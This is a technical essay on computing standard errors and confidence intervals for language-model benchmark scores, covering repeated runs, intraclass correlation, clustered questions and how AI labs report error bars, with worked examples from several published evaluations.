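The second part comes from the choice of questions. If the questions are independent draws from the population, θ̄ is an average of N independent success rates and has variance Var(θ)/N. The two parts are uncorrelated, because the errors from the runs average zero whichever questions the benchmark contains. Their variances therefore add, and the variance of the score around generalized accuracy is

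( Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/R ) / N.

In the made-up benchmark, Var(θ) is 0.16 and E[θ(1 − θ)] is 0.09. With 100 questions and five runs on each, the first formula gives 0.09/500 and the second gives (0.16 + 0.018)/100. The pooled formula gives 0.25/500. The table shows the resulting standard errors and intervals.

| Method | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for benchmark accuracy | 1.34 | 47.4% to 52.6% |
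| Pooled | 2.24 | 45.6% to 54.4% |
| Correct for generalized accuracy | 4.22 | 41.7% to 58.3% |

The pooled interval is wrong for both purposes. Over many repetitions with new questions, it would contain the generalized accuracy only about 70% of the time. Over many repetitions with the same questions, it would contain the benchmark accuracy about 99.9% of the time, so it is much wider than it needs to be.

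An evaluator can calculate both standard errors without knowing θ. For generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages each row of five results, finds the standard deviation of the 100 averages, and divides by √100, as Miller recommends for repeated runs. The variance of the row averages is Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/R, which already includes differences between questions and between runs, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate the two parts separately. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator needs only the variance within questions. Averaging the unbiased estimate from the previous section, p̂(1 − p̂) × R/(R − 1), over questions and dividing by NR gives the variance of the score.

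### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

The pooled formula can be written as (0.16 + 0.09)/500. It wrongly divides the variance between questions by 500, as if every run had used a new question. The evaluator should divide this variance by 100 for generalized accuracy, because there were only 100 questions, and leave it out for benchmark accuracy, because the questions are fixed.

The size of the mistake depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ, here 0.16/0.25 or 0.64. Dividing the correct variance for generalized accuracy by the pooled variance gives

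1 + (R − 1)ρ.

Statisticians call this ratio the design effect. The pooled interval is too narrow for generalized accuracy by a factor of the square root of the design effect, √(1 + (R − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.64 and five runs, the design effect is 3.56 and the interval is 1.89 times too narrow. The 500 results carry about as much information as 500/3.56, or 140, independent observations. More runs would raise this number, but never above N/ρ, which is 156.

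For benchmark accuracy, the correct variance is 1 − ρ times the pooled variance, so the pooled interval is too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), regardless of the number of runs. In the example, where ρ = 0.64, this factor is 1.67. For generalized accuracy, the pooled interval is too narrow, by a factor that grows with the number of runs per question. At the same ρ, that factor is 1.28 with two runs and 6.4 with 64.

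Both factors equal 1, and the pooled interval is correct, only if ρ is zero.

### One run on each question

With one run per question, the design effect is 1 whatever the value of ρ. The ordinary binomial formula is then correct for generalized accuracy, even if some questions are trivial and others are impossible for the model. Each run uses its own freshly drawn question and passes with probability μ, so the results are independent and identically distributed. If the evaluator had run 500 different questions once each, the standard error would have been 2.24 points, which is what the pooled formula gives.

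The binomial formula still gives too wide an interval for benchmark accuracy, as the comparison of sweeps showed (5 points instead of 3). The evaluator can't correct this from single runs, because the spread of θ can't be estimated from one result per question. NIST likewise concludes that the simple method of dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by √N gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy.

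The result requires questions to be drawn separately, so it fails if several questions share a reading passage. It also applies only to pass/fail scoring. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 technical report used the binomial formula even for benchmarks that award partial credit. Scores between 0 and 1 vary less than pass/fail scores with the same average, so those intervals tend to be too wide.

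### Sixteen models on 99 programming problems

The LeetCode experiment measured how wrong the pooled interval is in practice. Zhou and colleagues started with the 100 newest free problems on the site in March 2026 (18 easy, 55 medium and 27 hard). Under the more detailed of their two prompts, scores ranged from 30.9% for Qwen-Max to 86.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They excluded two of the 16 models from their medians because of inconsistent or uncontrollable settings.

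For the other 14, at the experiment's low temperature, ρ ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. At that median, with five runs per problem, pooled intervals should be 1.99 times too narrow for new problems and 1.98 times too wide for the fixed set. The measured medians were 2.05 and 1.96. The two factors are similar only because of these values of R and ρ. With 20 runs per problem and the same ρ, the pooled interval would be almost four times too narrow for new problems and still about twice too wide for the fixed set.

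The next table gives the full widths of the 95% intervals for three of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Score | ρ | Pooled | New problems | These 99 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.59 | 6.9 | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 0.78 | 8.6 | 18.2 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.95 | 8.4 | 18.6 | 1.9 |

Qwen-Turbo almost always got the same result on all five runs, so its accuracy on the benchmark is known to within about a point. Its accuracy on new problems could easily be nine points higher or lower than its score.

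The intervals for new problems came from a bootstrap, which estimates how much a score varies by recalculating it on many artificial datasets. To make each dataset, Zhou and colleagues drew 99 problems with replacement from the real ones, then drew five runs with replacement from each chosen problem's five. The second step counts some of the runs' randomness twice, because a problem's observed pass rate already includes it. They found that this double counting widened the intervals by less than 5%, which roughly offset the bootstrap's slight tendency to make intervals too narrow.

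To check coverage, they simulated 1,000 datasets for each of three models, drawing success rates from beta distributions that matched the model's results.

| Nominal 95% interval | Contains generalized accuracy | Contains benchmark accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60–72% | almost 100% |
| Bootstrap over problems, then runs | 95–96% | 100% |
| Standard error of the row averages | 93–95% | 100% |
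| Variance within problems only | 12–48% | 91–95% |

The last method is the right one for benchmark accuracy, but its coverage fell to 91% for the simulated version of Qwen-Turbo. When nearly every problem has five passes or five fails, the estimate of the variance within problems depends on the few problems with mixed results.

The choice of accuracy also affects which models an evaluator can tell apart. Zhou and colleagues compared each model with the next one in the ranking, using the same resampled problems for both. For accuracy on new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were unresolved at the 95% level, including all the pairs among the top three. For accuracy on the benchmark's own 99 problems, judging by the published interval widths, about nine of the 15 gaps are larger than the randomness of the runs would explain. Qwen-Plus, for example, scored 4.0 points more than GPT-4.1,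 and the margin of error for that difference on the fixed set is about 2.9. Qwen-Plus is very probably the better model on these problems, but the experiment doesn't establish that it would be better on new ones.

### More runs or more questions

Repeated runs can improve an estimate of generalized accuracy, but they don't reduce the variance between questions. In Miller's example with θ uniform from 0 to 1, two runs per question instead of one reduce the variance of the score by a third. Four runs reduce it by half, six by five ninths, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

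Unlimited repetition divides the variance of a one-run score by 1/ρ. This limit, which Zhou and colleagues call the variance ceiling, is 3 in Miller's example and 1.56 in the made-up benchmark, where repetition can reduce the standard error from 5 points to no less than 4. On LeetCode, the median ceiling was 1.34. Across the 14 models, unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by a median of only 14% and a maximum of 23%. The ceiling was similar under the two prompts, with a median difference of 0.05.

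If only runs cost money and questions are free, the evaluator should use every run on a new question. For a fixed total of NR runs, the variance of the estimate of generalized accuracy is Var(θ)/N plus a term that depends only on the total, so using more questions reduces the variance. The table shows three ways to divide 500 runs among questions from the made-up population.

| Questions | Runs on each | Standard error, generalized accuracy | Standard error, benchmark accuracy |
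|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 50 | 12.7 | 1.3 |

The last column is the same in every row because the precision of benchmark accuracy depends only on the total number of runs. The figure applies to a different set of questions in each row, though, and in the first row the evaluator could not estimate the 1.3 from the results.

Good questions are often expensive, though. Someone has to write each one, check the answer and make sure that it hasn't appeared in the model's training data. Suppose a new question costs c_q and a run costs c_r, so the total cost is N(c_q + R × c_r). For a fixed budget, minimising the variance for generalized accuracy gives the best number of runs per question:

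R* = √( (E[θ(1 − θ)] / Var(θ)) × (c_q / c_r) ).

With the median variances from LeetCode, R* is 0.53 × √(c_q/c_r). Five runs per problem are then best if a problem costs 88 times as much as a run. R* exceeds 1 when a problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as a run, but because the number of runs must be whole, two runs are better than one only when the ratio is above about seven.

The number of runs per problem doesn't need to be exact. If a problem costs ten times as much as 88 runs, the best number is about 16, but using five would make the interval only 1.3% wider. If a problem costs a tenth as much as 88 runs, using five would make it 9% wider. Zhou and colleagues therefore see a different reason to repeat runs: to estimate ρ, the variance ceiling and the interval for benchmark accuracy, none of which can be estimated from one run per problem. They recommend two or three runs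 as a pilot, but warn that the estimates will be rough. Using two or three runs on half the problems, they estimated ρ on the other half with an average error of about 0.1.

A benchmark with few questions can look much more informative than it is when the evaluator repeats each one. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, tested agents five times on each of 15 tasks with transport and city data. The best configuration passed all five runs on 14 tasks and four out of five on the other, for a score of 98.7%. Both the pooled formula and the row averages give a standard error of 1.3 points. Suppose the agent always failed one in ten such tasks and always passed the rest. A random set of 15 tasks would include none that it fails 21% of the time, and repeating those 15 tasks a thousand times wouldn't reveal the problem. García-Carrasco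 and colleagues limit their conclusions to the configurations they evaluated and don't claim to cover data engineering as a whole.

### Intraclass correlations for agents

Agents that search the web and use tools can go wrong in more ways from run to run, so we might expect lower values of ρ than on LeetCode. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured ρ with 64 runs per question on two benchmarks. GAIA contains reasoning and tool-use questions at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. Estimates ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA and from 0.50 to 0.74 on FRAMES.

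They recommend the pooled formula for the standard error of the score, with the number of questions times the number of runs in the denominator. Later in the paper, they give the correct variance for generalized accuracy, with separate terms for questions and runs. The two formulas disagree whenever questions differ in difficulty. The intervals in their tables are much wider than the pooled formula would produce and closely match those computed from the row averages, as the following comparison of two models with web search shows.

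| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ρ | Published margin (points) | Margin from the pooled formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.56 | ±8.7 | ±1.4 |
| 1 (53 questions) | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.77 | ±9.4 | ±1.6 |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.30 | ±5.6 | ±1.2 |
| 3 (26 questions) | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.63 | ±16.2 | ±2.4 |

The published intervals are therefore reasonable for generalized accuracy, but a reader who applied the recommended formula to similar data would get intervals about five to seven times too narrow.

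Mustahsan and colleagues also found that ρ seemed to fall as they added runs. For GPT-4o on the easiest GAIA questions, the estimate was 0.65 with two runs and 0.56 with 64. Their formula largely explains the drop, which they attribute to regression to the mean. They estimate the variance between questions from the variance of each question's average score, without subtracting the part due to randomness between runs. This inflates the estimate most when there are few runs. Starting from the 64-run estimate, this bias alone would give about 0.64 at two runs. Zhou and colleagues avoid the bias by subtracting the variance within questions, divided by the number of runs, from the variance of the averages.

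ρ is a share of the total variance, so it can be low even when a model's runs rarely disagree, because a model that fails nearly everything has little variance of either kind. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a value below 0.5 as poor reliability and read GPT-4o's 0.30 on the hardest level as a sign that single runs are unreliable. From their figures, though, two runs of GPT-4o on the same question at that level would disagree about 9% of the time, compared with about 19% for GPT-5, whose ρ is twice as high. A better measure of a model's consistency is E[θ(1 − θ)], which is half the probability that two runs on a randomly picked question disagree.

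Comparing ρ is more informative when average scores are equal, because the total variance is then the same. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A set of models scored about 83% both on word problems about tables of penguins and on questions about whether an argument is logically valid. Results on the same question were more consistent for the penguin task, but they differed more from one question to another. Repeated runs would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic task, while extra questions would help more for the penguin task.

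### The error bars that laboratories publish

The error bars that AI companies publish often describe accuracy on a benchmark's fixed set of problems. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* (April 2025) reports 95% intervals calculated by resampling the model's attempts at each problem. Resampling doesn't change the problems, so the intervals leave out the variance between problems. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned that the intervals could be too tight for very small datasets, especially when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts.

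With few attempts, these intervals can be too narrow even for benchmark accuracy. If the model passed all five attempts at a problem, every resample will contain five passes, as if θ were known to be 1. On average, resampling R attempts reproduces only (R − 1)/R of the true variance within problems, so with five attempts the intervals are about 11% too narrow. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, this kind of bootstrap interval contained the benchmark accuracy 86% to 91% of the time. With a single attempt per problem, the interval would have zero width.

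Anthropic appears to use a similar method. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, quotes Anthropic's label for some recent results, "Error bars computed by bootstrap sampling within problems." The label most naturally means that the problems stay fixed, as in OpenAI's procedure. Arawjo complains that it doesn't specify whether the bars show standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what confidence level. On the made-up benchmark, the bars could extend about 1.3 points on either side if they show standard errors, or about 2.6 if they show 95% confidence intervals, compared with 8.3 for the 95% interval for new questions.

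Labels elsewhere are often no clearer. Arawjo found that Google DeepMind reported a mathematics system's accuracy with standard errors, while Scale AI described the margins on its leaderboard only as a "range". METR, which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, labelled its bars as 95% intervals. A bar of one standard error covers the true value only about 68% of the time, even when the standard error is right for the claim. A complete label would also specify whether the calculation resampled questions, runs or both.

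*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports intervals from 500 resamples of a benchmark's 615 questions. These intervals describe generalized accuracy. The same resampling works for both of the study's measures, one that gives partial credit and one that requires an answer to meet every criterion.

A company can legitimately publish an interval for benchmark accuracy, which shows how much the score would change if it ran the same test again. But companies often use the results to support wider claims. OpenAI's safety advisers reviewed the results in the system card when they judged whether the models had reached the company's "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. That judgement concerns what a model could help someone do in the world, and the test problems are only examples of this. In the made-up benchmark, a 95% interval for benchmark accuracy would cover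 generalized accuracy only about 47% of the time.

Repeating the whole benchmark and looking at the spread of the scores has the same limitation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* makes this point about training curves, which show a model's score at successive stages of training. When two models' curves are compared, every point on both comes from the same questions, so even if one curve stays above the other, they don't show how the gap would change with a different set of questions.

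### Questions that nobody drew at random

The formulas for generalized accuracy assume that the questions are drawn at random from a population, which Miller calls hypothetical, infinite and unseen. A critic may doubt that this population exists. Zhou and colleagues concede that their problems are not a random sample. The closest real population they can define is the free LeetCode problems released in a certain period, and they have nearly all of those. They therefore regard the interval for new problems as an idealisation and also report the interval for the fixed set.

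Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, rejects the whole exercise. He was responding to a long checklist from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS that asks authors to explain their error bars. He points out that some benchmarks have very few questions (he gives 15 for the AIME mathematics test) and advises readers to "Just look at the answers!" He argues that it is already interesting if a machine can solve even one of these problems.

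Recht is right about some claims. One correct proof is enough to show that a model can prove a theorem, and an interval adds nothing. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* also accepts that the choice of questions doesn't matter when people care only about a specific list, such as the published questions of a driving test. But looking at 15 answers won't tell us how many the model would get right on another attempt. Recht has little objection to the checklist's original question, which asked for error bars over repeated runs with different random seeds. His argument is therefore strongest against intervals for generalized accuracy.

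Researchers, however, rarely limit their claims to the questions they tested. In the discussion under Hullman (2025), *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models*, one participant replies to Recht that papers routinely present a new method as better in general, not just in a couple of scenarios. If a claim extends to new questions, its uncertainty should too. Another participant answers that overgeneralising is a systematic error, which error bars don't measure. He had tried several of the top models on a coding leaderboard, and their ranks didn't match his experience because his programming language, tools and prompts differed from the benchmark's. In such cases, precise error bars could give a false impression of rigour.

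That is a good reason not to treat the wider interval as a complete account of the uncertainty, but it doesn't justify publishing a narrower one. The wider interval at least includes the effect of testing 100 questions rather than 10,000. Like the pooled interval and the interval for benchmark accuracy, it leaves out any systematic difference between the benchmark and the work a user has in mind.

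De Finetti's theorem gives a way to interpret the wider interval without assuming that someone drew the questions from an infinite population. If a reader considers a new question exchangeable with those in the benchmark, with no reason to expect it to be easier or harder, and could say the same of any number of further questions, the theorem supplies the mixing distribution. The population then follows from the reader's judgement. That judgement can be wrong, for instance if the model saw the benchmark's questions in training and won't have seen the new one.

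Sampling that isn't random can also make the interval too wide. Suppose the designers of the made-up benchmark know which questions are easy for the model and always include exactly 50 of each kind. The model's accuracy would then be 0.5 on every version of the benchmark, so the choice of questions would add no uncertainty. The standard error for generalized accuracy would be 1.34 points instead of 4.22. Designers who balance topics and difficulty achieve some of this reduction, but they can't know a new model's success rates in advance.

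Sometimes the tested questions are a random sample from a real population. Mustahsan and colleagues tested models on 50 questions picked at random from the 824 in FRAMES, to save money. GPT-5 scored 77%, with an interval from 69% to 86%. That interval estimates the score GPT-5 would get on all 824 questions. It is about 3% too wide, because the researchers drew the 50 questions without replacement from a finite list.

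Where no such list exists, an evaluator can test the assumption by collecting more questions. Zhou and colleagues could run GPT-4.1 on the next 99 problems that LeetCode releases. If the new problems are like the old ones, the two scores should differ by less than about 13 points 95% of the time. A larger gap would suggest that the problems had changed or that the model had already seen some of the old ones.

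## Questions that share a source or subject

The standard errors for new questions in the previous section assume that each question is drawn separately from a population, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage may lose marks on sixteen questions. Other benchmarks translate each problem into several languages or group their questions by academic subject. Results on two questions from the same group can agree more often than results on two questions picked separately, just as results from two runs on one question do.

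### Shuffling within groups

Suppose a model answers several questions about passage A and several about passage B, once each. If an evaluator knows nothing that distinguishes the questions about the same passage, shuffling results within each passage leaves the joint probability of all the results unchanged. Swapping results between passages can change it, because one passage may be harder than the other. Statisticians call this partial exchangeability. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) illustrates it with exam results, where students may be exchangeable within a school but not between schools.

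De Finetti extended his theorem to this case in 1938. Each passage now has its own hidden rate, p, which is the average of θ over the questions that someone could ask about it. If the groups could go on indefinitely, the probability of a particular pattern with s passes in n questions on A and t passes in m questions on B is

∫∫ p_A^s (1 − p_A)^(n − s) × p_B^t (1 − p_B)^(m − t) dF(p_A, p_B).

The mixing distribution F now covers both rates jointly, so it also describes how much results on one passage help predict results on the other. If p_A and p_B are independent under F, results on A don't help predict results on B. If the two rates are always equal, the labels don't matter and all the results are exchangeable. *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021) quotes de Finetti, who called the connection between groups "analogy" and regarded full exchangeability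 as its limiting case.

Often nothing distinguishes the passages either, so we can also swap whole passages, each with all its results. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) calls this combination hierarchical exchangeability. It is weaker than full exchangeability because each result has to stay with its passage.

Larger benchmarks have more levels. The multiple-choice benchmark MMLU divides its questions into 57 subjects and groups those subjects into four domains: science and engineering, humanities, social science, and other. Each level has its own hidden quantity.

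| Level | Hidden quantity | What we can shuffle within it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | θ, the chance that a run on this question passes | Runs |
| Subject | p, the average of θ over the subject's questions | Questions |
| Domain | the average of p over the domain's subjects | Subjects |

Suppose a benchmark has D domains, K subjects in all, N questions in all and R runs on each question, with equal numbers at every level. If each level is a random draw from a larger population, the variance of the score is

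V_domain/D + V_subject/K + V_question/N + V_run/(NR),

where each V is the variance that its own level adds. This extends the formula for generalized accuracy by two terms. More runs reduce only the last term, and more questions from the same subjects reduce only the last two.

### The clustered standard error

An evaluator doesn't need to estimate these variances separately. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which comes from the social sciences. Here a cluster is a group of questions that the benchmark's designers drew together, such as all the questions on one passage. If n is the number of questions, s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the overall score, the squared standard error is

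(1/n²) × [ Σ (s_i − s̄)² + Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) ],

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. The first sum gives the ordinary squared standard error, apart from a negligible correction. Each product in the second sum is positive when both questions score above average or both score below, and negative when they fall on opposite sides. If questions in a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If they always agree, each cluster counts as a single observation.

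The evaluator can calculate the same number more quickly by adding up the deviations from the overall score within each cluster and squaring each total. The squared standard error is the sum of these squares divided by n². Suppose the overall score is 0.5 and a passage has five questions. If the model passes all five, the deviations add up to 2.5, and the square is 6.25. If it passes three, they add up to 0.5, and the square is 0.25. For unrelated questions the square would average 1.25, so the standard error is much larger when the model passes every question on some passages and fails every question on the others.

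Suppose the 100 questions in the made-up benchmark come from 20 passages with five questions each, and that on each passage either all five questions have θ = 0.9 or all five have θ = 0.1. With one run per question, the results on two questions from the same passage have a correlation of 0.64. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.64 = 3.56, the same as for five runs on one question, and the standard error rises from 5 points to 9.4. If the evaluator also runs each question several times, averaging the runs on each question and then applying the clustered formula to the averages is enough.

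Miller calculated both standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Two of these are RACE-H, a set of reading-comprehension questions from school exams, and MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
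| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

The square of the ratio is the design effect. If the clusters on each benchmark were of equal size, the correlation between two questions in a cluster would be about 0.54 on DROP, 0.28 on MGSM and 0.09 on RACE-H. Unequal clusters raise the design effect, so these figures are probably a little high. The ratio also depends on cluster size. With RACE-H's correlation of 0.09, DROP's sixteen questions per passage would still give a ratio of about 1.5. Miller concludes that the intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report are probably too narrow for reading-comprehension benchmarks, because they don't account for questions that share a passage.

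MGSM can also be grouped by language, since a model may be weak in Swahili on every problem. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), describes a version of the formula for data grouped in two ways. It adds the variance from clustering by problem to the variance from clustering by language, then subtracts the part that both include. Whether an evaluator should use it depends on the claim. A score for MGSM's ten languages needs clusters only for the problems, but a claim about languages in general would rest on a sample of ten.

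### Six hundred requests from sixty originals

Benchmark designers sometimes create the clusters themselves by rewording each question to get a larger test. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents break European Union law while carrying out ordinary requests. In one scenario, an agent at a car insurer has to summarise a video of an accident, and it fails if it also switches on voice detection. The researchers wrote 60 requests, ten for each of six areas of law. They then used a language model to produce nine variants of each by changing names, identification numbers and minor phrasing, bringing the total to 600. They ran each of seven models ten times on every request.

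The runs are therefore grouped by request, and the requests by original. Lichkovski and colleagues accounted for both levels of grouping by averaging the runs on each request and clustering the 600 averages by original.

| Model | Share of runs that were legal | 95% margin, 600 separate requests | 95% margin, 60 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | ±3.8 | ±9.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 45.4% | ±2.7 | ±8.0 |
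| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | ±3.6 | ±9.2 |

A pooled interval over all 6,000 runs would have had a margin of about 1.3 points, roughly a seventh of the clustered margin for GPT-4.1. The published table gives two identical intervals for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is probably a copying error, since the clustered interval was about 2.5 to 3 times as wide as the other for each of the remaining six models.

With ten requests in each cluster, the ratio of the two margins can't be much more than √10, or 3.16. Kimi K2's ratio is 3.0, so its results hardly changed when the names and numbers did. The 600 requests gave about as much precision as 65 to 100 independent ones, depending on the model. So the 540 variants added little information about how the models would handle new kinds of request, though they did test whether small changes in wording matter.

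The variants also had a drawback. Lichkovski and colleagues discarded runs in which the agent didn't call the tool that the request required, and in the worst category the agent called it in only about 30% of runs on the enlarged benchmark. The legality rates describe only the remaining runs, and clustering them differently can't correct for any difference between them and the discarded runs.

### Fifty-seven subjects

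Lin and colleagues applied the hierarchy of domains, subjects and questions to MMLU. They tested six small open models on all 14,042 questions, taking the most probable answer letter as the model's answer. Accuracy varied greatly by subject. Gemma 2 9B, for example, got 39% of questions right in its worst subject and 95% in its best.

Some of this variation could be luck, since accuracy on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 points. To check, Lin and colleagues randomly split each subject's questions into two halves and correlated the subjects' scores on the two halves, repeating this 500 times for every model and domain. The average correlations ranged from 0.66, for Qwen3 0.6B in science and engineering, to 0.95, for Gemma 3 4B in the humanities. So the subjects differ consistently, and an evaluator can't treat all 14,042 results as exchangeable once their subject labels are known.

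The split-half check doesn't show that the subjects are exchangeable, which the interval also requires. Subjects that differed in fixed, predictable ways would produce equally high correlations. Lin and colleagues call the check a diagnostic, not a formal test, and concede that the domains are coarse, since college biology and college mathematics are in the same one.

They then calculated a 95% margin for each model's average accuracy over the 57 subjects. This margin allows for differences between subjects within each domain and is four to seven times as wide as the margin for independent questions, but only part of the increase comes from dependence. A simpler calculation treats the 57 subject accuracies as 57 observations, like the row averages in the previous section, and gives a margin of 1.96 times their standard deviation, divided by √57. The table compares the three margins in percentage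 points.

| Model | Average score | Standard deviation between subjects | Margin, independent questions | Margin, 57 subject averages | Margin from Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 46.5% | 9.7 | 0.82 | 2.5 | 3.29 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.6% | 15.0 | 0.83 | 3.9 | 4.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.5% | 16.9 | 0.82 | 4.4 | 5.20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.3% | 11.7 | 0.82 | 3.0 | 4.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72.5% | 15.5 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 5.26 |
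| Qwen3 8B | 76.4% | 12.3 | 0.72 | 3.2 | 4.70 |

For Qwen3 0.6B and Gemma 2 9B, about 70% of the widening comes from differences between subjects. The rest comes from the method. Lin and colleagues use a tail bound, which limits how often an average can fall far from its mean without assuming a normal distribution. At the 95% level, the bound multiplies the standard error by 2.72 instead of 1.96. They also replace the variance between subjects with an upper limit on it. Treating the four domains as fixed narrows their margin, because it then excludes differences between domains, which the simpler margin includes.

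With 57 subjects, the normal approximation is good enough for most purposes, so I would report the simpler margin. Even this margin is three to five times as wide as the one for independent questions, so Lin and colleagues' main conclusion holds for anyone who wants to generalise to new subjects.

### When to cluster

The wider interval is needed when the subjects themselves are a sample, because each sampled subject brings in a whole block of questions. Differences between subjects don't by themselves make the ordinary interval too narrow. If the designers of a benchmark had picked every question separately from a large pool covering all subjects, the binomial formula would be correct for one run per question, as in the previous section, however much the subjects differed.

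Economists usually justify clustering standard errors by noting that results within a group are correlated. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) object that this reasoning would support clustering wages by age group just as much as by state, and offers no way to choose between them. If the researcher sampled individuals and is estimating an average, the need to cluster depends on whether the population contains groups that are missing from the sample.

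They demonstrated the point with a simulated population of 10 million people in 100 groups. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. They repeatedly sampled about 1% of the people at random, and every group was represented. The ordinary 95% interval contained the true average effect 95% of the time. The clustered standard error was about seven times as large, and its interval contained the true effect every time. If the 100 groups had instead been a random sample from 1,000, the clustered standard error would have been the correct one. The sample would have looked the same in both cases, so no calculation on the data could have shown which standard error to use.

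For reading comprehension, evaluators should cluster by passage, because they want to know how a model does on passages in general, not just the 588 in DROP. For MMLU, the margin of error depends on the claim being made, and at least three claims are reasonable. If the claim is about exactly these questions, Gemma 2 9B's score has essentially no sampling error, because the model's most probable letter is the same on every run. If it is about new questions in the same 57 subjects, the margin for the overall share of correct answers is roughly 0.7 points, slightly less than the binomial margin because the mix of subjects is fixed. If it is about new subjects, the margin for the average over subjects is about 4 points.

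The last of these claims needs the 57 subjects to resemble draws from a population, but MMLU's designers chose them. One could still regard a 58th academic subject as exchangeable with the others, and de Finetti's theorem would then justify treating the subjects as draws from a population, as it did for questions. Exchangeability is plausible if the new subject is another university course, but much less so if it is running a warehouse. Some of the subjects are also closely related, such as high-school and college versions of the same subject. If a model's strengths and weaknesses carry over between related subjects but not to a new one, 57 overstates the number of independent observations and the margin is too small. On the other hand, the designers spread their subjects over many fields, which should make the average steadier than a random selection would. It is hard to know which effect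 is larger, so the 4 points are best read as a rough indication of the uncertainty.

Economists often recommend clustering at the coarsest level available, to be safe. Abadie and colleagues reject this advice because it can make intervals far too wide, even in large samples. MacKinnon and colleagues are more sympathetic to it when there are many coarse clusters, and warn that clustering too finely produces false findings more often as each cluster grows. Both positions are compatible with choosing the level based on the claim, if that level has enough clusters to estimate the variation between them.

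### Too few clusters

The clustered formula tends to underestimate the standard error when there are few clusters. It uses each cluster's deviation from the sample average, which is itself pulled towards the clusters in the sample. With G clusters of equal size, the formula gives on average only (G − 1)/G of the true variance, or three quarters when G is 4. The estimate also varies a lot from sample to sample, and an interval based on an estimate that happens to be too small will often miss the true value.

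The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contains the true value when the evaluator uses Miller's formula with the usual multiplier of 1.96. The figures are calculated assuming clusters of equal size whose averages follow a normal distribution. The last column gives the multiplier from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. Under the same assumptions, using that multiplier and multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1) restores 95% coverage.

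| Clusters | Coverage with 1.96 | Correct multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 3.18 |
| 6 | 87% | 2.57 |
| 10 | 90% | 2.26 |
| 20 | 93% | 2.09 |
| 57 | 94% | 2.00 |

In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) cite a common rule that clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters. They add that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time, which is close to what the table implies. MacKinnon and colleagues say that no number is safe, since 20 clusters are enough in favourable cases but even 200 are too few in unfavourable ones.

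Problems usually arise when clusters differ greatly in size. MacKinnon and colleagues describe simulations in which one cluster held half of the data. As the number of other clusters rose to 200, the false positive rate of a nominal 5% test climbed towards 50%. Very small clusters do little harm but also add little, so a benchmark with five long passages and fifteen single-question passages effectively has five clusters. Averaging over subjects, as Lin and colleagues did, avoids the problem on MMLU by giving every subject the same weight.

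MacKinnon and colleagues find that the jackknife, a leave-one-out method, is usually more reliable when clusters are unequal. The evaluator recalculates the score G times, omitting a different cluster each time, and adds up the squared differences from the full score. Multiplying the sum by (G − 1)/G gives the squared standard error. The recalculated scores also show when the full score depends heavily on one passage, because omitting that passage changes the score by several points.

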